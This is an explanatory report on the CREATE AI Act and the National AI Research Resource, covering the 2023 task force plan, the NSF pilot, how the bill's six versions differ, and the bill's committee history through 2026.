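# The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

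## What the National AI Research Resource is and where the idea came from

The CREATE AI Act is a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress that would write into law a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models and training for researchers and students. Its full name is the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, would oversee the resource. Democrats Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the House in July 2023. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), on 27 July. A companion bill has the same or nearly the same text as a bill in the other chamber,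 so that both chambers can work on it at once.

That first attempt lapsed when the Congress ended, and the bill's sponsors have since reintroduced it. As of December 2026, it is still not law. In June 2026, the House Science Committee adopted a substitute from Obernolte that replaced the entire text of the current House version, H.R. 2385, and approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), lists no later step. The bill will lapse again if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

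Congress creates programmes and pays for them in separate laws. An authorization creates a programme or permits spending on it, and an appropriation provides the money. The CREATE AI Act is an authorization, so passing it would not by itself fund any computing. An agency that already has money and general powers can start work before Congress authorizes a programme by name, as NSF did with a NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Most of what exists of the NAIRR today came about without the bill.

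### What researchers need, and how a federated resource supplies it

Compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models, is the expensive part of AI research. Training a model means repeatedly passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the government's main planning document for the resource, cites published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. That is thirty-two times the cost for a model about fourteen times as large. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

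Researchers also need data, which often has to be stored near the computers that process it. A training set can run to many terabytes, which would take hours to move over an ordinary internet connection. Some of the most useful sets, such as medical records and confidential government statistics, are open only to vetted people in secure systems. Researchers also need access to models that others have trained, because a scientist who wants to find out why a large commercial model fails can rarely build one to study. The 2023 Senate text provides for this access through an application programming interface, which lets a researcher's software send queries to a model on another organisation's servers.

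Test facilities, or testbeds, are simulated or real environments in which researchers try out an AI system under controlled conditions. The NAIRR Task Force distinguished comparison testbeds, which measure whether a new method beats an old one, from validation testbeds, which help developers decide whether a whole system is ready for the next stage. A robotics group without its own laboratory could use either.

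The NAIRR would supply all this as a federated system, which the Task Force defines as a set of semi-autonomous, decentralized resources that share standard protocols so they can work together and exchange information. Each university, national laboratory or cloud company keeps its own machines and data. A researcher applies for an allocation of computing time or cloud credit, then signs in once through a common portal, picks a machine and a dataset from a catalogue and submits the job. The job runs wherever the hardware is, and the portal records all of the researcher's usage in one place.

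The resource does not have to be a single new supercomputer, and the planners did not want the central operator to run all the hardware. They wanted at least one machine in the federation to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, but left open whether to buy it or use an existing one. Many small allocations on scattered machines can serve thousands of students, but they cannot support one very large training run.

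### From a request for a study to a $2.6 billion plan

Congress first took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NSF to set up a task force after consulting the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The task force was to "investigate the feasibility and advisability" of such a resource and propose a roadmap. The Act listed nine topics for the roadmap to cover, including ownership, security, civil liberties, barriers to using government datasets, and a way to sustain the resource with federal and private money.

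NSF and OSTP appointed twelve members to the task force in June 2021, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The task force held eleven public meetings. According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), a majority voted in January 2023 to approve the final report, which came out on 24 January.

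The NAIRR Task Force concluded that the resource was both feasible and advisable, and gave it four goals, which were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It based the governance plan on the country's shared physics facilities, such as synchrotrons, where one agency looks after the core of the machine and others pay for the experimental stations around it. The NAIRR would have a single home agency, which most members thought should be NSF. A small programme office there would fund and oversee an Operating Entity, a nongovernmental organisation that would run the portal, train users and coordinate the providers day to day. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction, and those agencies would pay for the computers and data.

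The members considered giving the whole resource to one agency, which would have been simpler. They rejected this because the agency would probably have shaped the resource around its own mission and left other agencies' researchers without what they needed. The drawback was that the money would have to come through several agencies' budgets, each dependent on its own appropriation.

The plan also included a secure zone for sensitive data and an open zone for everything else. Small businesses could use the resource if they held certain federal research grants. The Task Force wanted the resource to start with 48 to 60 million node-hours a year, with each node containing four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. That would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 node-hours each. Alternatively, it could give 25,000 people 1,000 node-hours each and let up to 40 teams a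 year work on a problem on the scale of GPT-3, with somewhat more than half a million node-hours per team. Full capacity would be three times as large.

The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, rounded down from $2.65 billion: $2.25 billion for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. Because hardware ages quickly, the plan called for a new group of providers every two years, with each group costing $750 million and lasting six years. The Task Force estimated that a little under half of a typical award would buy equipment and the rest would pay to run it.

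The estimate is a fairly rough extrapolation. The Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted it for unmet demand at the time, and arrived at about $53 million for every 1,000 users. It then allowed for growth in the number of AI researchers. This method assumes that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced research computers did in those years. That assumption was already doubtful in 2023 for people who train large models, and it has become more doubtful since.

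The Task Force ended its report by asking Congress to authorize and fund the NAIRR, and it supplied draft legislative language. The CREATE AI Act followed six months later. Its Senate sponsors cited the report in their findings.

### The pilot and its contributors

The Task Force had also outlined a stopgap in which the programme office could buy extra time on existing machines and open it to AI researchers at once, while Congress and the agencies built the full resource. President Biden took up the idea of a pilot in Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch one. MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, fairly traces the first mandate for the NAIRR to this order, since the 2020 Act had asked only for a plan.

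NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, exactly a year after the report. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies as partners: the Departments of Energy, Defense, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, the defence research agency DARPA, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the weather and ocean agency NOAA, and the Patent and Trademark Office. Twenty-five companies, nonprofits and philanthropies also joined, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir.

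Federal agencies mostly contributed resources they already had. The Department of Energy kept its Summit supercomputer running for the pilot and offered AI testbeds. DARPA provided datasets from its programmes, and the Department of Agriculture provided its farm census. NSF contributed university machines it already supported, including Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

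Companies contributed products and services, and three of them stated the value of their contributions. In its announcement, *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, NVIDIA pledged $30 million in technology over two years. Of that, $24 million was computing time on NVIDIA's DGX platform, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models, which SiliconANGLE (2024) described as reserved for work on AI safety and societal impact. Cerebras, a chip company, contributed time on its AI supercomputers, and Weights & Biases gave free licences to its developer tools.

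Those three pledges total $51 million, whereas the Task Force had wanted $750 million for providers over any two years. The comparison is a little unfair to the pilot because these announcements give no price for its federal machines. But unlike hardware that the programme controls, credits and borrowed time can end if a company declines to renew them.

NSF divided the work into four parts. NAIRR Open handles ordinary allocations of computing and other resources, and NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, handles research on sensitive data. NAIRR Software studies how to make tools work across systems. NAIRR Classroom serves teachers and students. The first research calls favoured safe and trustworthy AI, with health care and environmental and infrastructure sustainability as the main applications.

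### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but his administration did not shut down the pilot, which NSF had launched a year earlier, within the order's deadline. By September 2025 the pilot had 14 federal agencies and 28 private-sector partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, a notice on a research community's website. That month NSF opened a competition for a permanent operator through *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which asked for full proposals by 4 February 2026.

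The San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego, won $35 million over five years to establish and run the NAIRR Operations Center in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the award on 1 September 2026. Frank Würthwein, the San Diego center's director, leads the Operations Center. The winners know the plan well, since Würthwein briefed the Task Force in 2021 and Stanzione, who still heads the Texas center, was a member.

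The Operations Center belongs to the NAIRR itself. NSF describes it as the resource's "operational backbone", which will coordinate the providers, run the national portal, train and support users, and move suitable functions from the pilot into a lasting programme. The Task Force planned a similar role for the Operating Entity, but with a much larger budget. The award averages $7 million a year, while the Task Force thought the Operating Entity would need roughly $60 million a year and set aside $10 million a year for the portal and the integration of resources alone. The award pays for organisation, services and coordination but not a new fleet of computers, so the providers still have to supply the computing.

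A month earlier, on 4 August 2026, NSF had announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs will bring state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies into regional partnerships to give researchers and students more computing and train people to use it. NSF presented the programme as a response to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report by the OSTP director, Michael Kratsios.

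That $100 million is not NAIRR money, because the hubs are a separate NSF programme. NSF lists them among three programmes whose projects the NAIRR Operations Center will coordinate with, and says it wants to connect regional resources with those of the NAIRR. The second programme, Integrated Data Systems and Services, builds national data infrastructure and has made awards worth $83 million. The third helps scientists get more out of existing datasets. Each programme has its own funding, and NSF has so far promised only coordination, though researchers may one day be able to use the hubs' machines through the NAIRR portal.

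## What the bill provides, and how its versions differ

The CREATE AI Act began in 2023 as S. 2714 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 5077 in the House, and committees in both chambers rewrote it in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the full text of S. 2714. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered that committee's replacement for the House bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024). Neither version became law. Representatives Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025 as H.R. 2385, which restores most of the 2023 wording.

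Two more versions followed in 2026. S. 4441, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), is much shorter than any earlier version. Obernolte's June substitute, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), shortens Lofgren's text and adds some language from S. 4441. It removes a steering body led by the White House, a one-year deadline and a reserved share of computing for work on safety and related topics, all of which were in the bill it replaced. The committee's phrase "conforming and technical changes" is therefore a poor description of the substitute.

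All six texts would add a new title on the NAIRR to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and put NSF in charge of the resource, but they have much less in common beyond that.

| Version | Must NSF build it? | Who runs it | Priority for safety and related work | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Yes, within a year | Steering subcommittee, NSF office, outside operator | Reserved share, plus priority when demand is high | No sum; fees |
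| Senate text, 2024 | Yes, within a year | NSF office, outside operator | None | No sum; fees |
| Lofgren's substitute, 2024 | Only if the pilot is "successful" and money is available | Steering subcommittee, NSF director, outside operator | Optional | $430 million a year, fiscal 2025–2030; fees |
| H.R. 2385, 2025 | Yes, within a year | Steering subcommittee, NSF office, outside operator | Reserved share, plus priority when demand is high | No sum; donations and fees |
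| S. 4441, 2026 | Yes, within a year | NSF office; outside operator optional | None | No sum; contributed resources and fees |
| House substitute, 2026 | Only if the pilot is "successful" | NSF director; outside operator optional | None | No sum; contributed resources and fees |

### Who governs the resource

The 2023 and 2025 bills would create a steering subcommittee of officials from several federal agencies. The OSTP director would chair it and choose its members. The subcommittee would approve the NAIRR's operating plan, help select the Operating Entity and measure the resource's performance at least once a year. A Program Management Office at NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would run the competition for the Operating Entity and replace the winner if its work proved unsatisfactory. This structure is close to the one the Task Force proposed. It would give the White House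 firm control over the resource, because the OSTP director would both chair the subcommittee that approves the operating plan and choose its members.

Both 2024 rewrites reduced OSTP's control. Lofgren's version kept the subcommittee but gave it three co-chairs: the OSTP director, the NSF director and a member who would change every year. The subcommittee could only make recommendations on the operating plan. The Senate committee's version dropped the subcommittee and gave its decisions to the NSF office, which would consult other agencies on the budget. The 2025 House bill restored the OSTP-led version from the 2023 bill, except that the subcommittee would "review" the NAIRR's budget instead of "request" it.

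S. 4441 has no subcommittee either. It places the NSF office inside the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the part of NSF that funds research computing, and lets it delegate operational tasks to outside organisations "as needed". The 2026 House substitute has neither the subcommittee nor the office. NSF's director would set up the NAIRR in coordination with the existing Interagency Committee on AI, and "may" appoint an Operating Entity. Both 2026 texts keep annual reports but drop the periodic independent assessment that every earlier version required.

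The House Science Committee's 2026 text makes the operator optional but assigns the user portal, the training of new users and the annual performance report only to the Operating Entity. If NSF appointed no operator, it could presumably do these things itself, but no clause would require it to. This gap may never matter, since NSF has already chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center for similar work. A more technical problem is that both 2026 texts require any outside operator to be "nongovernmental" without defining the term, and elsewhere list state governments separately from nongovernmental bodies. It may therefore be unclear whether the San Diego center, which belongs to a state university, qualifies.

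The substitute also adds a requirement that staff be citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents of the United States. That would rule out hiring engineers on temporary work visas.

### What NSF must build, and by when

Four of the texts, including the 2025 House bill and S. 4441, give NSF's director one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR. The other two, Lofgren's substitute and the 2026 House substitute, impose the duty only if the director determines that the pilot "is successful". Neither defines success or sets a date for the decision. The director could therefore make the finding on the day the bill became law, or never make it and leave NSF with no duty to establish the NAIRR.

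Both conditional texts identify the pilot by citing Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked well before the committee adopted the 2026 substitute. The outdated citation is probably harmless, because it only identifies the programme the director has to judge.

The versions also differ in how closely they specify the resource. The four texts from 2023 to 2025 contain a long list of what NSF must offer if appropriations allow. The list includes a mix of on-site and cloud computing, an open-source software environment, an interface for querying AI models, curated datasets, and a catalogue of open testbeds. It also includes technical training, an effort to open federal statistical data to NAIRR users, and a "data commons" where researchers share data, code and models.

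The U.S. Senate's 2026 bill reduces all this to a single line: "computational resources, data, software, models, testbeds, and educational resources". The 2026 House substitute lists the same six items and lets the director add others. NSF would be freer to adapt as the technology changes, but it could also legally leave out the less glamorous parts, such as the data commons.

No version of the bill specifies how much compute the NAIRR must have, how many people it must serve or how large a model its users should be able to train, though the Task Force had proposed figures for all three. NSF could therefore satisfy any of the six texts with a fairly small resource. This is especially true of the two 2026 texts, which define the NAIRR's role as connecting researchers to resources that federal agencies, states and nongovernmental bodies provide. Both still allow NSF to acquire new resources,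 but S. 4441, unlike every other version, does not list expanding the country's research capacity as a purpose.

The House committee adopted one amendment to the 2026 substitute, from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. Obernolte's text already required NSF to write guidelines encouraging open-source release of resources developed to administer the NAIRR. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extends those guidelines to resources that others contribute, and adds that resources should be "interoperable across platforms". The committee overstates the change when it writes in its summary that the amendment "ensures" interoperability, since NSF would only have to encourage it "to the extent practicable". A company that contributed access to a closed model could keep the model closed. The amendment does not change governance, eligibility,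 priorities or funding.

### Who may use it

The basic eligibility rule has hardly changed since 2023. A user must be a researcher, educator or student based in the United States and belong to a qualifying organisation. Universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded research centres qualify. Employees of the agencies and research centres can also apply as individuals if they show a "mission-need". The two Senate rewrites add Congress and the courts.

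Small businesses qualify only if they have received funding from a federal agency. This would usually come from one of the two federal grant programmes for small firms, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer, but the wording covers other agency funding too. All six texts also waive the Small Business Administration's affiliation rule, under which the agency counts a company together with whoever controls it. A start-up controlled by a large investor would therefore still count as small.

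A start-up that has never had federal funding would not qualify under any version, whatever its size or the quality of its research. It could apply for a federal grant first. A founder who also holds a university post could apply through the university, since the test is the applicant's affiliation. The only other route is through the directors of NSF and OSTP, who can jointly admit further organisations. Five of the texts let them admit only a whole "category", such as all start-ups below a certain size. S. 4441 lets them admit a single organisation, which would be quicker for one company but might also invite lobbying. No version gives large technology companies an automatic right to use the resource, but the two directors could admit them.

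The rules on foreign ties changed more sharply in June 2026. Before that, every version excluded individuals. The U.S. Senate's S. 4441, for example, bars people from using the NAIRR if they work for, or have authority to act for, a country on a list in defence procurement law (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Lofgren's substitute went somewhat further and excluded people who work for a "foreign entity of concern", which can be a company or an institution.

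The House Science Committee's 2026 substitute applies its rule to the organisation instead: "A qualified entity may not operate within a foreign country of concern." Another statute defines these countries, which include China. If a US university runs a campus in China, its researchers in the United States would remain eligible under the earlier texts unless they individually worked for a listed government or, in Lofgren's version, a listed entity. On the plain wording of the substitute, the whole university would lose access, including students in the United States who have never been to China.

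The university could reasonably dispute that reading. The text does not define "operate", and if the campus is a joint venture with its own legal identity, the university could argue that only the joint venture operates in China. The plain reading would also have the absurd result of excluding the State Department, because federal agencies are qualified entities under the same clause and the department runs an embassy in Beijing. NSF would presumably look for a narrower interpretation, but a university could not be sure of access until NSF issued one.

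The same substitute is worded more loosely than the earlier versions in one respect, because it drops the explicit ban on individuals who work for those governments. It relies instead on existing research-security law, which includes restrictions on foreign talent-recruitment programmes and requires applicants for federal research money to disclose their other funding.

### Which projects come first

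Computing time will run short if the NAIRR is popular, so the rules for ranking applications matter about as much as the rules for applying. The 2023 and 2025 bills have the strongest ranking rules. The NAIRR's managers would have to consider whether a project concerns privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or the trustworthiness of AI systems when allocating compute. They would have to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects mainly about such topics, and consider those projects "on a priority basis" when demand exceeded supply.

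This requirement is weaker than it looks because it does not specify the percentage, and its list of topics ends with anything else that shows a project to be "in the public interest", which would cover much medical and climate research. NSF could meet the requirement in full while giving AI safety researchers little.

Obernolte and Beyer kept this rule in 2025 but took similar language out of the bill's stated purposes. The first purpose of the 2023 bill was to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and development. The 2025 bill replaced that phrase with language about stimulating "cutting-edge research" and the "strategic development" of AI capabilities. The 2023 bill also called for better access for researchers and students, "including groups historically underrepresented in STEM". The 2025 bill deleted those words and turned a programme of outreach to the same groups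 into a general effort to increase participation in STEM. It also removed civil rights and civil liberties from the subjects of its research audits and from the expertise required of the operator's staff.

The edits left some earlier language in place. The 2025 bill's findings still attribute "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers to a lack of computing and data, and the heading of the audit section still mentions civil rights. Stated purposes bind an agency less tightly than duties do. The reserved share of compute, which the 2025 bill keeps, would have mattered more to a safety researcher than the change in purposes.

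The other versions omit the reserved share. The U.S. Senate's 2024 text also has no priority, but it keeps "trustworthy" AI as a purpose and still requires audits of research on safety and ethics. The House Science Committee's 2024 substitute makes the priority something NSF "may" apply. Lofgren kept safe AI and access for underrepresented groups among the purposes. She also added outreach to students, with priority for underrepresented populations, including people from rural areas or with little access to computing.

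Both 2026 texts omit the priority. They also drop the audits of users' research and the minimum cybersecurity requirements that all four earlier versions contained. The House substitute still requires NSF to review the NAIRR's resources for concerns about safety, ethics, privacy and civil rights "pursuant to section 5603". Section 5603 set out procedures for this review in Lofgren's text, but the 2026 version of the section has none.

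A university group studying AI safety would be eligible under every version, but its priority would vary. Under the 2025 House bill, it could draw on the reserved share and would have priority when compute was scarce. Lofgren's substitute would let NSF decide whether to give it priority. Under the 2026 texts, it would have no legal advantage over a chemistry group that uses AI to screen molecules, since both texts list "research that employs artificial intelligence" as a purpose alongside research on AI itself. NSF could still choose to favour safety work, as it did in the pilot's first calls, and could stop doing so without Congress's approval.

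### Who pays

Only Lofgren's substitute authorizes a specific sum, $430 million for each fiscal year from 2025 to 2030. The six-year total of $2.58 billion is almost exactly the Task Force's estimate. All of it would go to NSF, whereas the Task Force had expected the money to come from several agencies' budgets. The House Science Committee approved text containing this sum in September 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* also lists the substitute as the version that passed. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

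The 2025 House bill has no such figure. Instead, it authorizes the NAIRR to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". Personal property here means movable goods, such as servers. The clause does not limit the size of a gift or regulate the conditions a donor might attach, so a cloud company could in principle become one of the resource's main funders.

Both 2026 texts leave out the donation clause and name no sum, but they allow contributions in kind, such as computing time or datasets, from companies, states and federal agencies. The House substitute also expressly authorizes the agencies on the Interagency Committee to provide resources or funding "as practicable and appropriate", and directs the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the NAIRR on the same terms. An agency with a tight budget could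 decide that a contribution was not practicable. The House Science Committee's list of amendments from the June markup includes no attempt to restore the $430 million. Congress could still appropriate money for the NAIRR without a figure in the bill, but the appropriations committees would have no target amount.

Fees are the other source of income. Every version lets NSF or the operator charge for access under a published schedule, which must include a free tier. If NSF offered each research group 1,000 free node-hours a year, a group that needed 5,000 could, under most versions, buy the other 4,000 at a price based on cost. Rates could differ between, for example, students and small businesses. S. 4441, however, allows cost-based charges for "specified eligible users" without limiting those charges to use beyond the free tier, so NSF might be able to charge some kinds of user from the first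 hour.

A federal agency normally must give the Treasury the money it collects. The 2023 bill made no exception for the NAIRR, but every later version lets the programme keep its fees. The U.S. Senate's 2026 bill is the more explicit of the two current texts. It names the Treasury rule it overrides and lets NSF spend the fees without a further appropriation.

Fees are unlikely to pay for much of the free tier, however. If charges only cover costs, a paying user's fees go toward that user's own computing. Free access would therefore depend on appropriations from Congress and contributions from others. No version of the bill sets a minimum amount of free access. In most versions, the amount depends on "appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand", so NSF could shrink the free tier to very little when funding is low and still comply with the law.

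## The bill's course through Congress, 2023 to 2026

Committees have approved the CREATE AI Act three times, twice in 2024 and once in 2026. There is no record of a vote on it by the full House or Senate.

A bill must pass both chambers within a single Congress, which lasts two years. Each chamber sends a new bill to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the vote is favourable, the committee "orders" the bill reported, meaning it recommends the bill to the full chamber. The committee must then file the bill, usually with a written report, which can take months. The majority party's leaders decide whether to give the bill time on the floor. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it.

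### The first attempt

Eshoo introduced H.R. 5077 on 28 July 2023, a day after the Senate bill, with one Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. The bill eventually had 68 cosponsors, 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics bill-tracking page *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence*. This imbalance was a weakness because Republicans held the House majority and controlled the floor schedule.

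The Senate Commerce Committee acted first, on 31 July 2024, a year after the bill's introduction. It adopted Young's substitute and approved S. 2714 by 19 votes to 7. The committee approved every other bill that day, including several on AI, by voice vote, according to Hill Heat's list of the session's results, *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024). A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted. The seven votes against S. 2714 are the only recorded votes against the CREATE AI Act at any of its three markups, though the tally does not show why those senators opposed it.

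The House Science Committee took up H.R. 5077 with eight other bills on 11 September 2024 and approved all nine by voice vote. The committee adopted Lofgren's substitute and one amendment to it from Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, who said the amendment made technical corrections OSTP had asked for. Nobody spoke against the bill, according to the transcript published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024).

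Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, said that authorizing the NAIRR would allow valuable research to continue, and stressed that none of the nine bills imposed burdensome regulation. Obernolte said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train. He said that the next generation of leading models would probably cost more than $1 billion each, which could shut universities out of the most advanced research. Lofgren said that the bill would "authorize and fund" the resource, though her substitute would only have authorized the money.

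The lack of dissent was partly arranged. Lofgren told members at the start that the committee had already reached consensus on every bill and amendment, and asked them to keep their speeches short. The voice vote therefore showed that the committee's Democrats and Republicans had made a deal, but not how hard either side would push for the bill afterwards.

Neither committee had filed the bill when Axios (2024) reported after the markup that it was "ready for floor action in both chambers", so the report was a little premature. The Senate Commerce Committee filed it on 17 December 2024, four and a half months after its vote and 17 days before the Congress ended. The House Science Committee apparently never did. Its page on the bill, *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023), lists the September markup as the last action.

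### Why two committee approvals were not enough

The bill got no attention on the floor of either chamber, according to FedScoop's report on its return the following year, *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*. It lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Congress never voted it down, so the reasons for its failure are open to interpretation.

Five days after the House markup, DLA Piper's lawyers warned in *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) that all nine bills faced an uncertain future because of limited time rather than any controversy. Congress was about to leave for the election campaign, and only the short session after the election would remain. They suggested that some provisions could "hitch a ride" on a year-end spending package or on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost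 always passes.

The second route had a good precedent in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as one division of the defense act for fiscal 2021. DLA Piper described the route only as a possibility, however, and did not report that anyone had tried it for the CREATE AI Act. No defense or spending law included the bill.

The House and Senate would also have had to reconcile their versions of the bill, as FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills* noted on the day of the House markup. The versions differed on money and on the steering subcommittee. These differences do not look impossible to negotiate, but doing so would have taken time, and the Senate committee did not file its text until a week before Christmas.

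Lack of time is therefore a good explanation of what happened in the last months of 2024, but the delays began much earlier. The Senate committee marked up the bill a year after its introduction, and the House committee did so after more than 13 months. If either committee had acted in 2023, the sponsors would have had all of 2024 to reconcile the texts and look for floor time.

DLA Piper's view that the bills were uncontroversial also fits the CREATE AI Act less well than most of the others. The Senate passes many minor bills by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Seven members of the Commerce Committee had voted against this bill. If one of them had been willing to object, the Senate's leaders would have had to use scarce floor time on it or drop it. This is only an inference, since neither FedScoop nor DLA Piper mentions an objection.

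### The bill returns under Republican sponsors

Eshoo retired from Congress in January 2025, and Obernolte took over as the bill's sponsor in the House, with Beyer as the leading Democrat. They introduced H.R. 2385 on 26 March and announced it on 31 March. Republicans now controlled both chambers, so having a Republican sponsor probably helped the bill. Obernolte said he was "cautiously optimistic". The bill had no Senate companion yet, and a spokesperson for Young told FedScoop that the senators were still making changes.

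The House bill then stayed in committee for 15 months. By the end of 2025 it had 25 cosponsors (19 Democrats and 6 Republicans), by AIP's count. By early September 2026 it had 34 (26 Democrats and 8 Republicans), according to LegiScan, half as many as H.R. 5077 had. But the Republican share has risen, from 12 of 69 sponsors in the previous Congress to 9 of 35 for the current bill, counting Obernolte.

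Young introduced S. 4441 on 29 April 2026, more than a year after the House bill. The same four senators led the effort as in 2023, but Heinrich, who had sponsored the earlier bill, was now a cosponsor. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, joined the next day. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, followed on 23 July, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site. The bill has four sponsors from each party. Wicker's support may be the most useful, because he chairs the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill.

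The Senate bill has made less progress than its list of sponsors might suggest. Soon after its introduction, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote in *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* that the Commerce Committee would probably consider it within weeks. The bill was not among the ten on the agenda for the committee's 16 September markup, *Executive Session 25* (2026). As of early September, PolicyRisk showed no roll-call votes on it. A voice vote would not appear there, but no account of one has surfaced either.

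### The June 2026 markup

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee considered ten bills on AI and data centres and approved them all. For H.R. 2385, it adopted Obernolte's substitute and Foushee's interoperability amendment by voice vote, then approved the amended bill 29 to 0. The committee did not count votes in 2024, so the June tally is better evidence that the bill has no organised opposition there.

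Obernolte again argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, as quoted in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Most of the debate that day was about other bills. One would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, and authorize $20 million a year for it. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a larger sum but did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill".

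Babin's remark suggests he thought a large sum would hurt a bill's chances on the House floor. The same worry may explain why Obernolte's substitute for the CREATE AI Act dropped the $430 million a year that the committee had approved in 2024, but no one Roll Call quoted gave that reason.

The committee also had disagreements. Foushee tried to amend a different bill to codify ExpandAI, an NSF programme that builds AI research capacity at less well-funded universities. The House Science Committee's list of results shows that it rejected her amendment in a recorded vote, although it had approved a standalone bill on the programme in 2024. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said that the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill on data centres' energy use if she offered an amendment to it. The unanimous votes therefore do not reflect every dispute, since some never reached a vote.

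The House had not acted on the CREATE AI Act by mid-September. In early September, LegiScan's history of the bill still ended with the June vote and listed no committee report, which would normally include a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That week the House passed a related bill on how much data centres should pay for new power. Most members probably consider data centres' effect on household electricity bills more urgent than computing time for researchers.

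### Could a larger bill carry it?

Obernolte is also pursuing the NAIRR through a much broader AI law. On 4 June 2026, three weeks before the markup, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of that law for public comment. Section 423 of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), is headed "National artificial intelligence research resource", and Roll Call confirmed that the proposal would put the NAIRR into law.

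A discussion draft has no formal standing in Congress, and its sponsors would have to introduce it as a bill before a committee could approve it. The draft would also tie the NAIRR to far more divisive proposals, which would override many state laws on AI and require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. The NAIRR is popular and might attract a few votes to the package, but it would then have to wait for Congress to settle the dispute over state laws.

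Lawmakers have already introduced the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports in a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia reported in July (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). If the package continues to break up, H.R. 2385 will remain the NAIRR's main route through the House.

LegiScan also lists H.R. 8516 as related to the CREATE AI Act. The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees in April 2026. A bill sent to that many committees usually covers a wide range of subjects, and any of those committees could slow it down.

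### The position in December 2026

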